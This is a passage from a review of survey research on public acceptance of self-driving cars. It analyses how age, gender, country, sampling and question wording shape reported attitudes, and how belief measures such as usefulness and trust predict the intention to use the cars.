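About 73% of Indian respondents wrongly said that the cars could operate in all conditions, compared with about 5% of Finns. These percentages combine the published figures for Enthusiasts, Neutrals and Sceptics. Some of the 71-point gap in enthusiasm between India and Finland may therefore come from a habit of agreeing or from careless reading. These can't explain the whole gap, because about 58% of British respondents made the same mistake, almost exactly the same share as in Turkey and Indonesia, but only 30% of the British were Enthusiasts, compared with 76% in Turkey and 74% in Indonesia.

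The shuttle survey also provides evidence that a tendency to agree with any statement doesn't fully explain the differences between countries. People in poorer countries agreed more that they would prefer driverless vehicles even at a higher price, but agreed less that they would want a button to stop the vehicle. That tendency alone would have raised both ratings.

Free-text comments avoid this problem because respondents have no statement to agree with. Bazilinskyy, Kyriakidis and de Winter (2015), in *An international crowdsourcing study into people's statements on fully automated driving*, had online workers sort 1,952 comments from earlier surveys into categories. Of the 792 comments that contained meaningful information about automated driving, 39% were positive and 23% were negative. People from richer countries were again less likely to write positive comments, although the commenters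 were about three-quarters men and had an average age of 33.

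## How the analysis changes the answer

Researchers can reach different answers about age even when they analyse the same survey. L3Pilot surveyed people in 17 countries about Level 3 cars and published the data, which several teams have reanalysed. *Acceptance of conditionally automated cars* (de Winter and Nordhoff, 2022) found a correlation of −0.21 between age and general acceptance. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (Saravanos, 2026) reports a beta of −0.023 for age and −0.030 for being a woman, and calls both "comparatively weak predictors" of the intention to use such a car.

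The correlation for age is about nine times the beta. The squared correlation is 4.4% of the variance, while the squared beta is about 0.05%. A squared beta is only a rough guide when predictors are correlated, but that does not explain a gap this wide.

### What the two studies measured

The two studies used different outcomes. De Winter and Nordhoff combined 41 answers, on topics from enjoyment to privacy, into one general score. Saravanos predicted only intention, measured with five questions about using or buying a Level 3 car. The difference probably matters little for age, because the questions about intention were among the most heavily weighted in the general score.

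*Drivers' Intentions to Use Different Functionalities of Conditionally Automated Cars* (Louw, Madigan and colleagues, 2021) provides a check using one question from the same survey, which asked whether people planned to use a car that could drive itself in a particular setting. When compared without adjusting for other factors, people aged 60 and over had the lowest intention in every setting. Age accounted for up to 5% of the variance in intention, which is compatible with a correlation of about −0.2. Gender accounted for less than 1%. Men had a stronger intention than women to use the cars on motorways, in traffic jams and on urban roads, but not for parking, so averaging the four settings understates the gender gap in the first three.

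Saravanos also put ages into four bands (18–22, 23–35, 36–55 and 56–69) and numbered them in order. The model therefore treats the first and second bands as being as far apart as the third and fourth, although the first gap is about 9 years and the second about 17. This loses a little information. If ages are spread evenly within each band, de Winter and Nordhoff's results imply a correlation of about −0.18 with the band numbers, compared with −0.21 with age in years.

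The coefficients for gender and age may be on different scales. The standard error for gender is about twice as large (0.006 against 0.003), as we would expect if the software standardized age but left gender as a plain difference between women and men. In that case, the comparable beta for gender would be −0.015. Either way, women and men with the same beliefs about the cars differ in intention by no more than 0.06 standard deviations.

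### Holding beliefs fixed

Most of the gap between −0.21 and −0.023 arises because Saravanos held people's beliefs about using the car fixed. The model, a version of UTAUT2, predicts intention from how useful, enjoyable and easy to use people expect the car to be, whether they think others would approve, and whether they expect to have the support they need. The coefficient for age therefore leaves out any difference in intention that arises because older people expect the car to be less useful or enjoyable.

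The published figures are detailed enough to estimate how much it leaves out. In a linear model, the raw correlation between age and intention equals the coefficient for age plus a term for each of the other predictors, which is that predictor's coefficient times its correlation with age. De Winter and Nordhoff found that older people gave lower ratings for enjoyment and usefulness (a correlation of −0.21) and for ease and support (−0.12). They give no figure for social influence, so suppose it was −0.15. With Saravanos's coefficients for the beliefs, the raw correlation would be:

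(0.57 × −0.21) + (0.08 × −0.12) + (0.33 × −0.15) − 0.02 ≈ −0.20

The terms stand for usefulness and enjoyment, ease and support, social influence, and age itself. Older people have a weaker intention to use the cars, but the difference is about nine tenths smaller among people with the same beliefs, so the two studies are compatible.

Saravanos also reports "total effects", which should include any influence that runs through other variables. For age and gender, these equal the direct effects because the software adds up only the routes that a researcher includes in the model, and this model has no route from age or gender to any of the beliefs. The match is therefore not evidence that age has no indirect influence. The model does have routes from social influence to the other beliefs, so the coefficient for social influence rises from 0.331 (direct) to 0.825 (total). A researcher could estimate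 the total effect of age by letting age predict the beliefs or by leaving the beliefs out.

Whether to hold beliefs fixed depends on the question. If a carmaker already knows how useful its customers expect the car to be, the adjusted coefficient suggests that knowing their ages would hardly improve its forecasts. Psychologists can use the same coefficient to judge whether the beliefs in the model account for most of the age gap or something important is missing. But a city council that knows only its residents' ages needs the raw difference, because its older residents expect less from the cars and that will affect how many of them use a new service.

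Holding a variable fixed is easier to justify when the variable distorts the comparison but isn't a result of age. If a pollster interviewed older people by telephone and younger people online, the interview method might explain some of the apparent age gap. Whether to hold education fixed is less clear-cut. Older people are less likely to have degrees because fewer people went to university when they were young. A researcher should hold education fixed to find out how ageing changes people's opinions, but not to describe how today's 70-year-olds differ from today's 30-year-olds.

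In this survey, the beliefs are also hard to distinguish from intention. Saravanos estimates that usefulness and intention would correlate at 0.966 if the survey had measured both without error, and suggests that people may partly have been expressing one broad attitude. Almost any trait will look unimportant in a model that controls for something so close to the outcome. For example, height would seem unrelated to weight in kilograms if the model also included weight in pounds.

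Even the remaining −0.023 may not accurately measure the influence of age apart from beliefs. Suppose people who love gadgets expect more from the car and are also keener to use it for other reasons. An older person who expects as much from the car as a typical 30-year-old is then probably unusually fond of gadgets. That fondness would offset some of the difference between the two, so comparing them would make age look less important than it is.

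Adjusting for other variables can reverse the direction of an association. De Winter and Nordhoff scored respondents on three overlapping groups of questions and used all three scores together to predict age.

| Group of questions | Correlation with age | Coefficient with the other two held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and trust | −0.19 | −0.07 |
| Ease and support | −0.12 | 0.09 |
| Enjoyment and usefulness | −0.21 | −0.23 |

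Older people expect the cars to be harder to use, although the coefficient of 0.09 alone might suggest the opposite. The positive coefficient means only that, among people with equal scores for trust and enjoyment, those with higher scores for ease tend to be older. De Winter and Nordhoff doubt that such coefficients mean much when the scores overlap this heavily.

### Acceptance peaks at about 30

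Acceptance does not change steadily with age, so a single correlation describes it poorly. De Winter and Nordhoff fitted a curve to the general acceptance score, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

score = −0.000611 × age² + 0.0365 × age − 0.3640

Because the coefficient of age² is negative, the curve rises and then falls, peaking at 0.0365 / (2 × 0.000611), or about 30 years.

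| Age | Score on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 18 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.18 |
| 40 | 0.12 |
| 50 | −0.07 |
| 60 | −0.37 |
| 69 | −0.75 |

The score never changes by more than a tenth of a standard deviation between the ages of 18 and 40, but it falls by almost nine tenths between 40 and 69.

Suppose this curve is correct and two teams each survey 400 people, one recruiting evenly from ages 18 to 40 and the other from ages 40 to 69. The expected correlation between age and acceptance is about 0.01 in the first survey, so that team will usually report that age makes no difference. In the second it is about −0.25, and that team will almost always report that older people are less accepting. Many surveys of online workers, including the one by Charness and colleagues, resemble the first survey.

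When researchers compare younger and older people, the gap in acceptance depends on the age at which they divide the two groups. If ages were spread evenly from 18 to 69, people aged 35 or under would score about 0.35 standard deviations higher on acceptance than everyone older. Dividing the same people at 60 would give a gap of about 0.61 standard deviations.

The exact peak age is uncertain because this type of curve has to be symmetrical, so the steep fall at older ages affects where it peaks. But Louw and colleagues found a similar pattern without assuming any shape. Intention was highest among people aged 30 to 39, though not significantly higher than among those aged 18 to 29. All other pairs of age groups differed significantly.

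De Winter and Nordhoff also found a curve that bends downwards in each of the 17 countries, but the age at which acceptance peaks need not be 30 in all of them. Such a curve can fall throughout adult life if it peaks at 15, or rise through most of it if it peaks at 55. The finding is therefore compatible with the very different correlations between age and intention that Nordhoff and colleagues report, such as −0.33 in Sweden and 0.12 in China. In China, Louw and colleagues found the strongest intention among people in their 30s and 50s and the weakest among those under 30, except for parking.

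The reanalyses are harder to reconcile for India. Louw and colleagues report that intention there fell significantly with age in all four settings, whereas Nordhoff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.00. Louw's team asked about plans to use a car in a particular setting, while Nordhoff's measure was partly about buying one. Louw's team also compared five age groups, which can detect a rise followed by a fall that a correlation would miss. Neither difference fully explains why one team found a steady decline and the other found none.

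### Pooling 17 countries

The correlation of −0.21 was calculated across all respondents, so it reflects differences between older and younger people in the same country and between countries with older and younger samples. Finland had the oldest respondents, with an average age of 50, and the smallest share of Enthusiasts, the people with a strong intention to use the cars. India had the largest share, and its respondents averaged 35. Across all 17 countries, the correlation between average age and the share of Enthusiasts is about −0.87. The pooled data would therefore show older people as less accepting even if age made no difference within any country.

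The published figures give a rough idea of how much this matters. Differences between countries account for about 9% of the variance in age and 19% of the variance in who is an Enthusiast, so their contribution to the pooled correlation is:

−0.87 × √(0.09 × 0.19) ≈ −0.11

Within countries, the correlations between age and intention reported by Nordhoff and colleagues average −0.12. They contribute only about −0.10 to the pooled correlation because some of the variance lies between countries. Adding the between-country part gives −0.21. This matches de Winter and Nordhoff's result exactly, but partly by luck, since this estimate is for intention and theirs is for general acceptance. Still, about half of the pooled association between age and acceptance seems to come from differences between countries.

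Researchers should hold country fixed, unlike beliefs, because growing older does not change a person's country. Richer countries tend to have older populations, and their people are less keen on self-driving cars. Louw and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.91 between a country's income per person and its average intention to use the cars. A correlation pooled across countries therefore attributes to age some of the difference between rich and poor countries.

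The result also depends on which countries L3Pilot happened to include. Finland alone accounts for about a fifth of what differences between countries contribute to the pooled correlation, so the correlation would have been weaker without Finland.

The same problem affects the fitted curve, because the mix of nationalities changes with age. Finns make up 5% of the whole sample but about 12% of those aged 56 to 69, whereas Indonesians make up 6% of the sample but only 2% of that age group. This shift accounts for some of the steep fall at older ages, but not all of it, because the separate national curves also bend downwards.

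Researchers can avoid the problem by subtracting each country's average age and score from those of its respondents, or by calculating the correlation within each country and averaging the results. Pooling can also hide an association, as it did for age in the earlier shuttle survey.

Saravanos also pooled the countries without including country in the model. The omission probably affected the age coefficient less, because in countries where people are keener on self-driving cars, they also rate the cars as more useful and enjoyable, so controlling for those beliefs removes much of the difference between countries. But Saravanos cautions that the results do not show that the model works the same way everywhere. An average would be a poor guide in any case, because the correlation with age varies so widely between countries.

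### Small effects and sample size

Age might also change how strongly a belief is tied to intention, an effect called moderation. Saravanos tested this for all five beliefs and found significant results for four. In older age bands, intention depended slightly more on expected enjoyment and usefulness, and slightly less on social influence and support.

These differences are tiny, and the largest, for enjoyment, is 0.027. At the average age, an extra standard deviation of expected enjoyment raises intention by 0.185 standard deviations. The increase is about 0.21 for people one standard deviation older and about 0.16 for people one standard deviation younger.

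*Gauging Public Acceptance of Conditionally Automated Vehicles in the United States* (2024) applied nearly the same model to 358 Americans and reported that age moderated none of the five links. The sample was too small to show whether Americans differ from people elsewhere. Saravanos had 18,603 respondents, about 52 times as many, so chance errors in the American study should be about seven times as large (the square root of 52). In that study, a true effect of 0.027 would be only about half a standard error from zero, and it would have to be about four times as large to be significant.

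The American study found that gender changed the link between enjoyment and intention, whereas Saravanos found no significant moderation by gender. Americans may differ in this respect, but chance is a plausible explanation. The American study tested age, gender and experience with each of nine driver-assistance systems against five beliefs, which makes 55 tests. With a 5% threshold, almost three would be significant on average even if none of the effects were real.

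### Three results from one Korean survey

Park and colleagues reported three conflicting results about age in a single paper. In July 2019 they surveyed 2,000 South Koreans aged 19 to 69, asking how they felt about the introduction of self-driving cars and about travelling in one. Acceptance averaged 1.28 on a scale from −5 to 5.

| Analysis | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Five age groups, from the 20s to 60 and over | p = 0.815 | No difference |
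| Two age groups, "low" and "high" | d = −0.53, p = 0.07 | Older people more accepting, but not significantly |
| Regression with attitudes, gender, income and education held fixed | beta = −0.075, significant | Older people less accepting |

The first and last results can both be right. Differences between the five age groups account for less than 0.1% of the variance in acceptance, so the raw association with age must be close to zero, unless acceptance varies with age within the groups. The regression compares older and younger people with the same attitudes, including their image of AI robots and how they would feel about self-driving taxis if they drove a taxi for a living. If older Koreans had more favourable attitudes on some of these measures, that could offset lower acceptance for other reasons and remove the raw difference. The opposite happened in the L3Pilot data, where holding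 beliefs fixed made the association with age much weaker.

Education is unlikely to be the offsetting variable. More educated respondents were more accepting, and older Koreans are less likely to have degrees, so this difference would make older people look less accepting in the raw data. The attitudes are better candidates, but Park and colleagues leave age out of their correlation table, so readers cannot check which attitudes, if any, were more favourable among older people.

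The two-group comparison is much harder to explain. Park and colleagues write that they divided people at the average, which for age was 45. Average acceptance was 0.00 in the "low" group, presumably the younger one, and 1.29 in the "high" group. If each group had contained about 1,000 people, a gap that large would have been highly statistically significant, and the average for the whole sample would have been about 0.65 instead of 1.28.

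Both the overall average and the p-value make sense if the "low" group contained only about ten people. Then the "medium" effect size that Park and colleagues report for age comes from a handful of respondents and is no evidence about younger and older Koreans in general. One guess is that the group was the 19-year-olds, who were too young for the youngest of the five age groups. The table might also contain a mistake. Only the original data would show who was in the group and whether the figures are right.

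A reviewer who counts studies could therefore classify this one in three ways.

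## How samples and question wording change the answer

Survey answers can conflict before anyone analyses them, partly by chance and partly because the surveys differ in who took part, what the researchers asked and when they asked it.

### Small samples miss small differences

A survey of 400 people has only about an even chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.10, and a survey of 200 has about a 29% chance. The standard error for n people is about 1/√(n − 3), which is 0.071 for 200 people, so the measured correlation has to be at least 0.14 (1.96 standard errors) to pass the usual 5% threshold. A true correlation of 0.10 is only 1.41 standard errors from zero, so the result is significant only if chance raises the measured correlation by at least another 0.55 standard errors.

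For an 80% chance of detecting the correlation, the true value has to be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, which takes about 780 people:

n ≈ ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.10)² ≈ 780

If two teams each survey 200 people from the same population, there is a 41% chance that one finds an effect of age and the other doesn't. In samples of this size, the correlations that reach significance average about 0.18, nearly twice the true value. Small surveys can therefore produce both null results and sizeable effects even when they all measure the same weak association.

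Some surveys are far smaller. In *Evaluating the acceptance of autonomous vehicles in the future*, Madridano Carrasco, Palos Lorite and colleagues (2023) surveyed 27 people who had just ridden round a 600-metre circuit near Madrid in a self-driving car supervised by an expert driver. They report no specific age or gender differences in interest in the technology or knowledge of it, but they give no statistical test. The sample included 14 women and 12 men, so a gender difference in high interest would have had to be about as large as 9 of the men against 4 of the women to be statistically significant. All 27 people said they would use an autonomous vehicle if they had access to one, although 78% were also worried about using one. Because everyone said yes, no trait could have predicted acceptance.

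### Who takes part

A large sample removes most of the chance error, but not the bias that comes from surveying unusual respondents. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI*, write that researchers mostly rely on convenience samples, students and online panels that people choose to join. These samples over-represent people who are younger, better educated and more experienced with technology.

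Student samples also contain too narrow a range of ages. If acceptance falls steadily with age, a sample whose ages are half as spread out will show roughly half the correlation. A correlation of 0.10 would fall to about 0.05, and researchers would need about 3,100 people instead of 780 for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Where people are recruited matters too. In *How does the setup of sample collection influence survey results*, Wörle, Kostorz and colleagues (2024) asked three groups in Germany largely the same questions about self-driving minibuses. One was an online panel whose members received a small payment. The other two were visitors to technical fairs and visitors to garden shows, both recruited from people who had stopped at an exhibition about self-driving vehicles.

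| | Online panel | Technical fairs | Garden shows | German census |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,078 | 169 | 181 | – |
| Women | 51.1% | 19.5% | 30.2% | 51.1% |
| Aged 66–75 | 21.3% | 7.1% | 8.8% | 9.9% |
| Aged 76 and over | 1.5% | 3.6% | 8.8% | 10.1% |

The researchers then weighted the answers so that all three groups had the same mix of ages and genders. The visitors were still more willing to use the minibuses, even when compared with people who used public transport as often as they did. *What Drives People's Willingness to Adopt Autonomous Vehicles*, a review, warns that surveys of experts or of people who visit pilot vehicles overlook large parts of the population.

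Recruiting enthusiasts can also hide a gender gap. Suppose men's interest in self-driving cars averages 0.2 standard deviations above women's, and people fill in a questionnaire only if their interest is more than one standard deviation above the women's average. Then 21% of men and 16% of women take part, and the gap among participants is only about 0.09 standard deviations. The gap shrinks because the cutoff excludes a slightly larger share of women than of men.

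The online panel's share of people over 65 is close to the census figure, but nearly all of those people are 75 or younger. Wörle and colleagues attribute this to the quotas, which used broader age groups than the table does. In the L3Pilot data, acceptance fell fastest at the oldest ages, so a panel with so few people over 75 will probably understate the age gap.

Leaving out non-drivers could have the opposite effect. Suppose that a fifth of people over 75 can no longer drive, and that half of them would use a robotaxi, compared with 20% of drivers in that age group. Across the whole group, 26% would use one, but a survey of drivers would find only 20% and make older people look more reluctant than they are.

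Many people who cannot drive have a disability, yet only 10% of the 91 survey studies reviewed in *Empirical evidence of bias in public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* included people with disabilities, and only 20% included racial minorities. *Autonomous vehicles and mobility for people with special needs* (2022) surveyed 1,861 people on board public transport to fill part of this gap, but this method misses people whose disabilities keep them off buses and trains.

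Random samples avoid many of these problems, but they usually need weighting too, which makes the results less precise. Rafe and Das used a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 Americans, recruited from a list of postal addresses. They calculate that the weighted results were only as precise as those from a sample of 3,993 people that needed no weighting.

### What the researchers ask

The same respondents give different answers depending on which vehicle the question describes. In *Assessing Public Perception of Self-Driving Cars*, Hewitt, Politis and colleagues (2019) asked 187 Americans from Mechanical Turk to read plain descriptions of six cars, one for each level of automation from 0 to 5, and to rate 26 statements about each car from 1 to 7. The Level 5 car, for example, had no steering or speed controls and would go wherever its owner told it to.

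Intention to use the car fell significantly from Level 1 to Level 2, from Level 2 to Level 3 and from Level 4 to Level 5. Perceived safety fell at the same three steps. Ratings of the more automated cars were still broadly positive, so a team could report that people accept self-driving cars if it asked only about Level 5, or that automation puts people off if it compared levels.

Two features of the design make the size of these drops uncertain. Everyone rated the cars in the same order, so the earlier cars may have affected opinions of the later ones. The Level 5 car also added the ability to drive itself on every road and removed the controls, and people might have accepted one of these changes but disliked the other. Because the Level 4 car drove itself only on motorways, its ratings may not apply to robotaxis, which are also Level 4.

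Respondents may not notice all the distinctions engineers make between levels of automation. Hewitt and colleagues asked people how important their hands, feet and eyes would be when using a car at each level. The ratings dropped sharply only between Level 4 and Level 5, and the researchers suggest that people see just two kinds of car, partly and fully automated. If so, even a carefully worded question about Level 3 may produce answers about automation in general.

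Acceptance can fall in every group without changing the gap between groups, and Hewitt and colleagues did not compare men with women or younger with older people. The European home interviews are still the clearest evidence that the vehicle described in a question can change such a gap. In those interviews, the gender gap widened as human supervision decreased.

The effect of automation can also reverse depending on which outcome a study measures. *Top-down norms and psychological empowerment* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites many studies in which acceptance fell as automation increased, but also work by Bansal and colleagues in which people would pay more for full than for partial automation. Someone can think that a fully automated car is worth more and still be less willing to ride in one.

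Two studies of "intention" may have asked different questions. *Critical Review regarding the Acceptance of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) notes that researchers use concepts and questions inconsistently. Hewitt and colleagues measured intention by asking whether people would use a car they had access to and whether they planned to obtain one. If women have less money to spend on cars than men, the second question will produce a wider gender gap than the first, whatever men and women think of the technology.

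People also answer differently about themselves and about others. *Acceptance of Automated Vehicles Is Lower for Self than Others* (Agarwal, De Freitas and colleagues, 2024) found that a nationally representative sample of 580 Americans preferred less automation for themselves than for other people, as did a second sample of 193. An experiment with another 803 people traced the difference to respondents' high opinion of their own driving, not to a belief that the automated car would be less capable when driving them.

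Question wording could change the gender gap. If men overrate their driving more than women do, a question about giving up one's own driving will reduce men's lead in acceptance, but a question about allowing the cars on public roads may not. Asking about a child travelling alone in a robotaxi would raise another worry, which mothers and fathers may not share equally.

A habit of agreeing with statements can distort comparisons between age groups as well as between countries. *Defining, measuring, and modeling passenger's in-vehicle experience and acceptance of automated vehicles* (2023) lists it as a source of bias, along with giving the answer that seems socially desirable. In the questionnaire by Hewitt and colleagues, both statements about intention are favourable to the car and all three about anxiety are unfavourable, so a person who tends to agree will score high on both. If older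 people agreed more readily than younger people, they would appear both more willing to use the car and more anxious about it than they are. Surveys would then understate the age gap in intention and exaggerate the gap in anxiety.

### When they ask it

Publicised crashes can change opinion within weeks. AAA found more fear of self-driving cars in April 2018, soon after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, than in late 2017. The gender gap was about 20 points in both surveys, but comparing women in one with men in the other would give a gap of 10 or 31 points.

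A self-driving car crash partway through a survey can distort its comparison of age groups. If an online panel fills its quota of young people in two days but needs three weeks to find enough older people, a crash in the second week will make older people look more fearful. Researchers can check for this by comparing people of the same age who answered before and after the crash.

Some groups may also react more strongly than others to a crash, so *Public attitude towards autonomous vehicles before and after crashes* (2022) examines attitudes by demographic group. As with the AAA Foundation's figures on trust, showing that a crash changed the gender gap would require directly comparing the change among women with the change among men.

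National polls make it harder to study how the arrival of robotaxis affects acceptance. If a tenth of a country's people live where robotaxis operate, and acceptance rises by 10 points among them, the national figure rises by only one point. A better test would be to survey people in a city before and after a service opens, and in a similar city without robotaxis at the same times.

### Growing older or belonging to a generation

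Older people may be less accepting of self-driving cars because ageing has made them more cautious, or because they grew up with less technology. A single survey cannot separate these explanations, because respondents of the same age were all born at about the same time.

Explaining acceptance by age or by generation leads to different forecasts. In the L3Pilot data, mostly from 2019, acceptance peaked at about age 30. If the peak is due to age, it will still be at about 30 in 2039, but if it is due to generation, it will have moved to about 50, because the same people will still be the keenest.

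Repeated surveys help separate the effects of age and generation, but events can also change everyone's opinion between one survey and the next. Suppose that acceptance falls by 0.02 standard deviations with each year of age, and that birth year and calendar year make no difference. People would give the same answers if age made no difference, but acceptance rose by 0.02 with each later birth year and fell by 0.02 among everyone with each calendar year. Researchers cannot tell these two cases apart by repeating the survey; they need other evidence about how events affected opinion. A peak is easier to interpret than a steady slope, because if acceptance still peaks at about age 30 in later surveys, generation alone cannot explain the pattern.

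The AAA Foundation's yearly surveys from 2019 to 2025 cover too short a period to show whether the gap between age groups comes from age or generation. In 2021, the share most comfortable with a Level 4 or 5 car was 14 points higher at ages 25 to 39 than at ages 40 to 64. Between 2019 and 2025, later birth years replaced only six of the 25 in the older group. If people keep their opinions as they age, this would have raised the older group's figure by about 4 points, a change that surveys of about 2,000 drivers of all ages could easily miss.

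### Bias in questionnaires and reports

The review of 91 studies also looked for bias in how researchers questioned people and reported the answers. Only half of the studies presented their questionnaire. The reviewers considered most of those questionnaires biased because they contained leading questions or suggestive information, or omitted questions they should have asked. The reviewers also compared the tone of each study's title and abstract with that of its results, and found the title and abstract more positive in 72% of the studies.

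Neither finding proves that the studies' results are wrong. Reviewers can disagree about whether a question is leading, and an abstract may sound more positive than the results because it opens with the crashes that self-driving cars might prevent.

These biases probably distort estimates of how many people accept the cars more than they distort comparisons between groups. A description that mentions only benefits may raise everyone's ratings, but it will change the gender gap only if it raises men's and women's ratings by different amounts. For comparisons, the missing questionnaires are a bigger problem than these biases. Without the exact wording, a reader may not be able to tell whether two conflicting studies asked about the same vehicle, or whether one asked about riding and the other about buying.

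### A survey that could settle more of the dispute

A better survey would randomly sample all adults, including non-drivers, with no upper age limit. Interviewers would visit people who don't use the internet. The researchers would recruit extra people over 75 and extra disabled people so that they could report on both groups, then weight the answers to match the population. They would also ask whether each person can drive, to help separate the effect of age from that of needing transport.

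Each respondent would read about either a Level 3 car or a robotaxi, chosen at random. The two descriptions would be equally long and give both drawbacks and benefits. Respondents would then answer separate questions about riding, owning, fear and price, with a mix of favourable and unfavourable statements. The passenger in the question could also be randomly varied between the respondent and a child.

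Testing whether the gender gap differs between robotaxis and Level 3 cars takes a large sample. About 780 people are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a gender gap of 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting that the gap is 0.2 standard deviations wider for robotaxis than for Level 3 cars takes about 3,100, because researchers have to estimate each gap from half the sample and then subtract one from the other. If weighting reduced precision as much as it did in the Pew survey, they would have to recruit about 4,250. Asking everyone about both vehicles would require fewer people, but the first description might affect answers about the second. If researchers randomized the order, they could check for this by looking only at each person's answers about the first vehicle.

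Before seeing the data, the team would publish the questionnaire and its planned comparisons, including the age groups and any variables it would hold fixed. It would report every gap, significant or not, with its margin of error.

The team would repeat the survey every year, questioning some of the same people and adding new ones. Saravanos likewise recommends following opinion over time, using nationally representative samples and measuring behaviour directly. In cities with robotaxis, respondents could agree to share their ride-hailing records. Researchers could then check whether the men and women who said they would take a robotaxi had done so, and compare them with people who used ride-hailing as often but had said they would not.

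## Trust, usefulness and perceived risk as predictors

Beliefs about self-driving cars, such as how useful or trustworthy they would be, predict acceptance much better than age, gender or education do. This is partly because survey questions about beliefs are often very similar to questions about acceptance. The same pattern would also appear if age and gender affect acceptance by shaping these beliefs.

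### From survey statements to predictors

Fred Davis developed the Technology Acceptance Model in the 1980s to explain why people take up computer systems. Its two main predictors are perceived usefulness, which is how much a person thinks a system would help them, and perceived ease of use, which is how little effort they think it would take. According to Liao and colleagues, researchers adapted the model to self-driving cars by adding trust, perceived risk and concern for the environment.

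UTAUT, the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, merged this model with seven others, and its successor UTAUT2 added enjoyment, value for money and habit. In *Using the UTAUT2 model to explain public acceptance*, Nordhoff, Louw and colleagues (2020) applied UTAUT2 to Level 3 cars, using answers from 9,118 drivers in eight of the L3Pilot countries. They left out value for money and habit because nobody could yet buy such a car. The table shows the other five beliefs, each with one shortened statement from the questionnaire.

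| Belief | Name in UTAUT2 | Example of a statement |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Performance expectancy | The car would help me reach my destination more safely |
| Ease | Effort expectancy | Learning to use the car would be easy for me |
| Social influence | Social influence | People whose opinions I value would prefer me to use one |
| Support | Facilitating conditions | I could acquire the knowledge I need to use the car |
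| Enjoyment | Hedonic motivation | Using the car would be fun |

Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers checked whether the statements about each belief measured the same thing, discarded those that did not, and combined the rest into one score per belief. They then estimated how strongly each score was related to intention with the other scores held fixed.

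Nordhoff and colleagues dropped 12 of their 24 statements about beliefs and intention because they either fitted poorly with the rest of their group or overlapped too much with statements from other groups. Enjoyment, social influence and usefulness all predicted intention. Age, gender and experience with driver-assistance systems also had significant effects, but each was below 0.10.

The risk perception approach comes from psychologists such as Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff, who studied how the public judges hazards. They argued that risk means different things to different people, so experts' estimates of danger cannot explain why the public accepts one technology and resists another. Researchers who follow them ask people about perceived risks and benefits, trust, knowledge, and the positive or negative image a technology brings to mind. People may accept a technology that seems risky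 if they expect enough benefit from it or trust those who run it.

### How well beliefs predict acceptance

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *What drives people to use automated vehicles?*, pooled data from 36 studies and fitted a version of the Technology Acceptance Model with trust and perceived risk added. Trust contributed most to acceptance, followed by usefulness, perceived risk and ease of use. Trust also contributed most in every subgroup, whether they divided the data by continent, level of automation or age.

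The other beliefs were less consistent predictors. Perceived risk was significant in only three subgroups: American samples, fully automated vehicles and middle-aged people. Ease of use was significant in every subgroup except those three. Middle-aged people may therefore give more weight to danger, and younger people to ease of use. But each subgroup contains only some of the 36 studies, so a belief could also lose significance because there was less data.

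This meta-analysis ranks trust above other beliefs as a predictor of acceptance, but the ranking does not include demographic traits. Zhang and colleagues used age to divide the data rather than including it in their model as a predictor alongside trust.

The 17-country L3Pilot data allow a more direct comparison. Saravanos used them to estimate how strongly each of the five UTAUT2 beliefs was related to the intention to use a Level 3 car, holding the other beliefs, age, gender and experience fixed.

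| Predictor | Beta |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.382 |
| Social influence | 0.331 |
| Enjoyment | 0.185 |
| Ease | 0.054 |
| Support | 0.028 |

The whole model accounted for 82.7% of the variance in people's intention to use self-driving cars. In the same survey, age alone accounted for up to 5% and gender for less than 1%. The model did not include trust, so these results cannot show whether trust matters more than usefulness.

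The 82.7% describes how well the model fits the people whose answers Saravanos used to estimate it. Saravanos also ran a harder test, predicting the answers of people left out of the estimation. For the five questions about intention, the squared errors were 38% to 55% smaller than if the average had been used as the prediction for everyone. Some drop from 82.7% is normal, because a single answer is harder to predict than a score that combines five. A simpler linear model made slightly smaller errors. The beliefs therefore help to predict intention, but UTAUT2's theory of how they influence one another does not improve the predictions.

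*Predicting Trust In Autonomous Vehicles* compares beliefs with a much wider range of traits. In its survey, 1,457 young adults, most of them at one American university, answered questions about their personality, politics, driving and technology use, and about the risks and benefits of self-driving cars. The researchers then trained a computer model to sort people into high-trust and low-trust groups. The table shows the model's accuracy with different sets of answers, averaged over the two groups, so guessing would score 50%.

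| Answers available to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything except beliefs about risks and benefits | 73.8% |
| Only beliefs about risks and benefits | 84.6% |
| All 130 measures | 85.8% |

Adding all the other measures to beliefs about risks and benefits made predictions of trust only 1.2 percentage points more accurate. Without the beliefs, the other measures still predicted trust almost 24 points more accurately than guessing. They added little to the beliefs because most of the information they provided about trust was already contained in them.

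The study cannot test whether age or education matters, because the average age was 20.7 and nearly everyone was a student or recent graduate. When the researchers left beliefs about risks and benefits out of the analysis, the best predictors were trust in technology companies and trust in carmakers.

### Attitudes and gender in South Korea

Park and colleagues tested the risk perception approach and demographic traits together in their South Korean survey. They approached 26,231 people online, of whom 3,973 took part and 2,000 completed the questionnaire. They set quotas so the sample would match the adult population on characteristics such as gender and region.

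The attitude questions were about AI robots, not cars. For perceived risk, respondents rated whether a future dominated by AI robots would be a disaster for humanity and whether intelligent robots could be daunting. For benefit, they rated whether the robots would help solve social problems and improve quality of life. They also rated their own knowledge of AI robots, how positive their image of robots was, and how trustworthy the robots and their makers were.

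In another question, respondents imagined that they drove a taxi and said how they would feel about self-driving taxis. Park and colleagues use the term "conditional value" for the idea that a person's opinion may depend on their circumstances.

Men averaged 1.80 for acceptance and women 0.80, on a scale from −5 to 5. This difference (d = 0.46) is about as large as the gender gap in concern that Charness and colleagues found in the United States. The table compares gender with the other predictors, first taking each alone and then holding everything else fixed. It omits age because the paper's results for age conflict.

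| Predictor | Correlation with acceptance | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Positive image of robots | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Favourable view as an imagined taxi driver | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Perceived benefit | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Trust | 0.28 | 0.03 (n.s.) |
| Being a woman | −0.23 | −0.14 |
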